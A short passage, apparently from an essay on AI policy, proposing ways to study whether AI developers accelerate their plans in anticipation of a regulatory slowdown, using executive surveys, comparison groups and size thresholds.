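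None of this would show what the companies expected. Someone would have to ask their executives regularly, in confidence, how likely they thought a slowdown was, when it might start and whether it would preserve their lead. Two companies that feared a slowdown equally could respond in opposite ways depending on their answer to the last question.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, like the power plants outside the first sulphur limit that Di Maria and colleagues used. Chinese developers are one possibility, since an American law would not bind them, but they learn from American models, so a slowdown would affect them too. A limit that applied only above a certain size of company or training run might allow a better comparison. Researchers could then see whether developers just above the threshold changed their plans before the limit took effect while those just below it did not.
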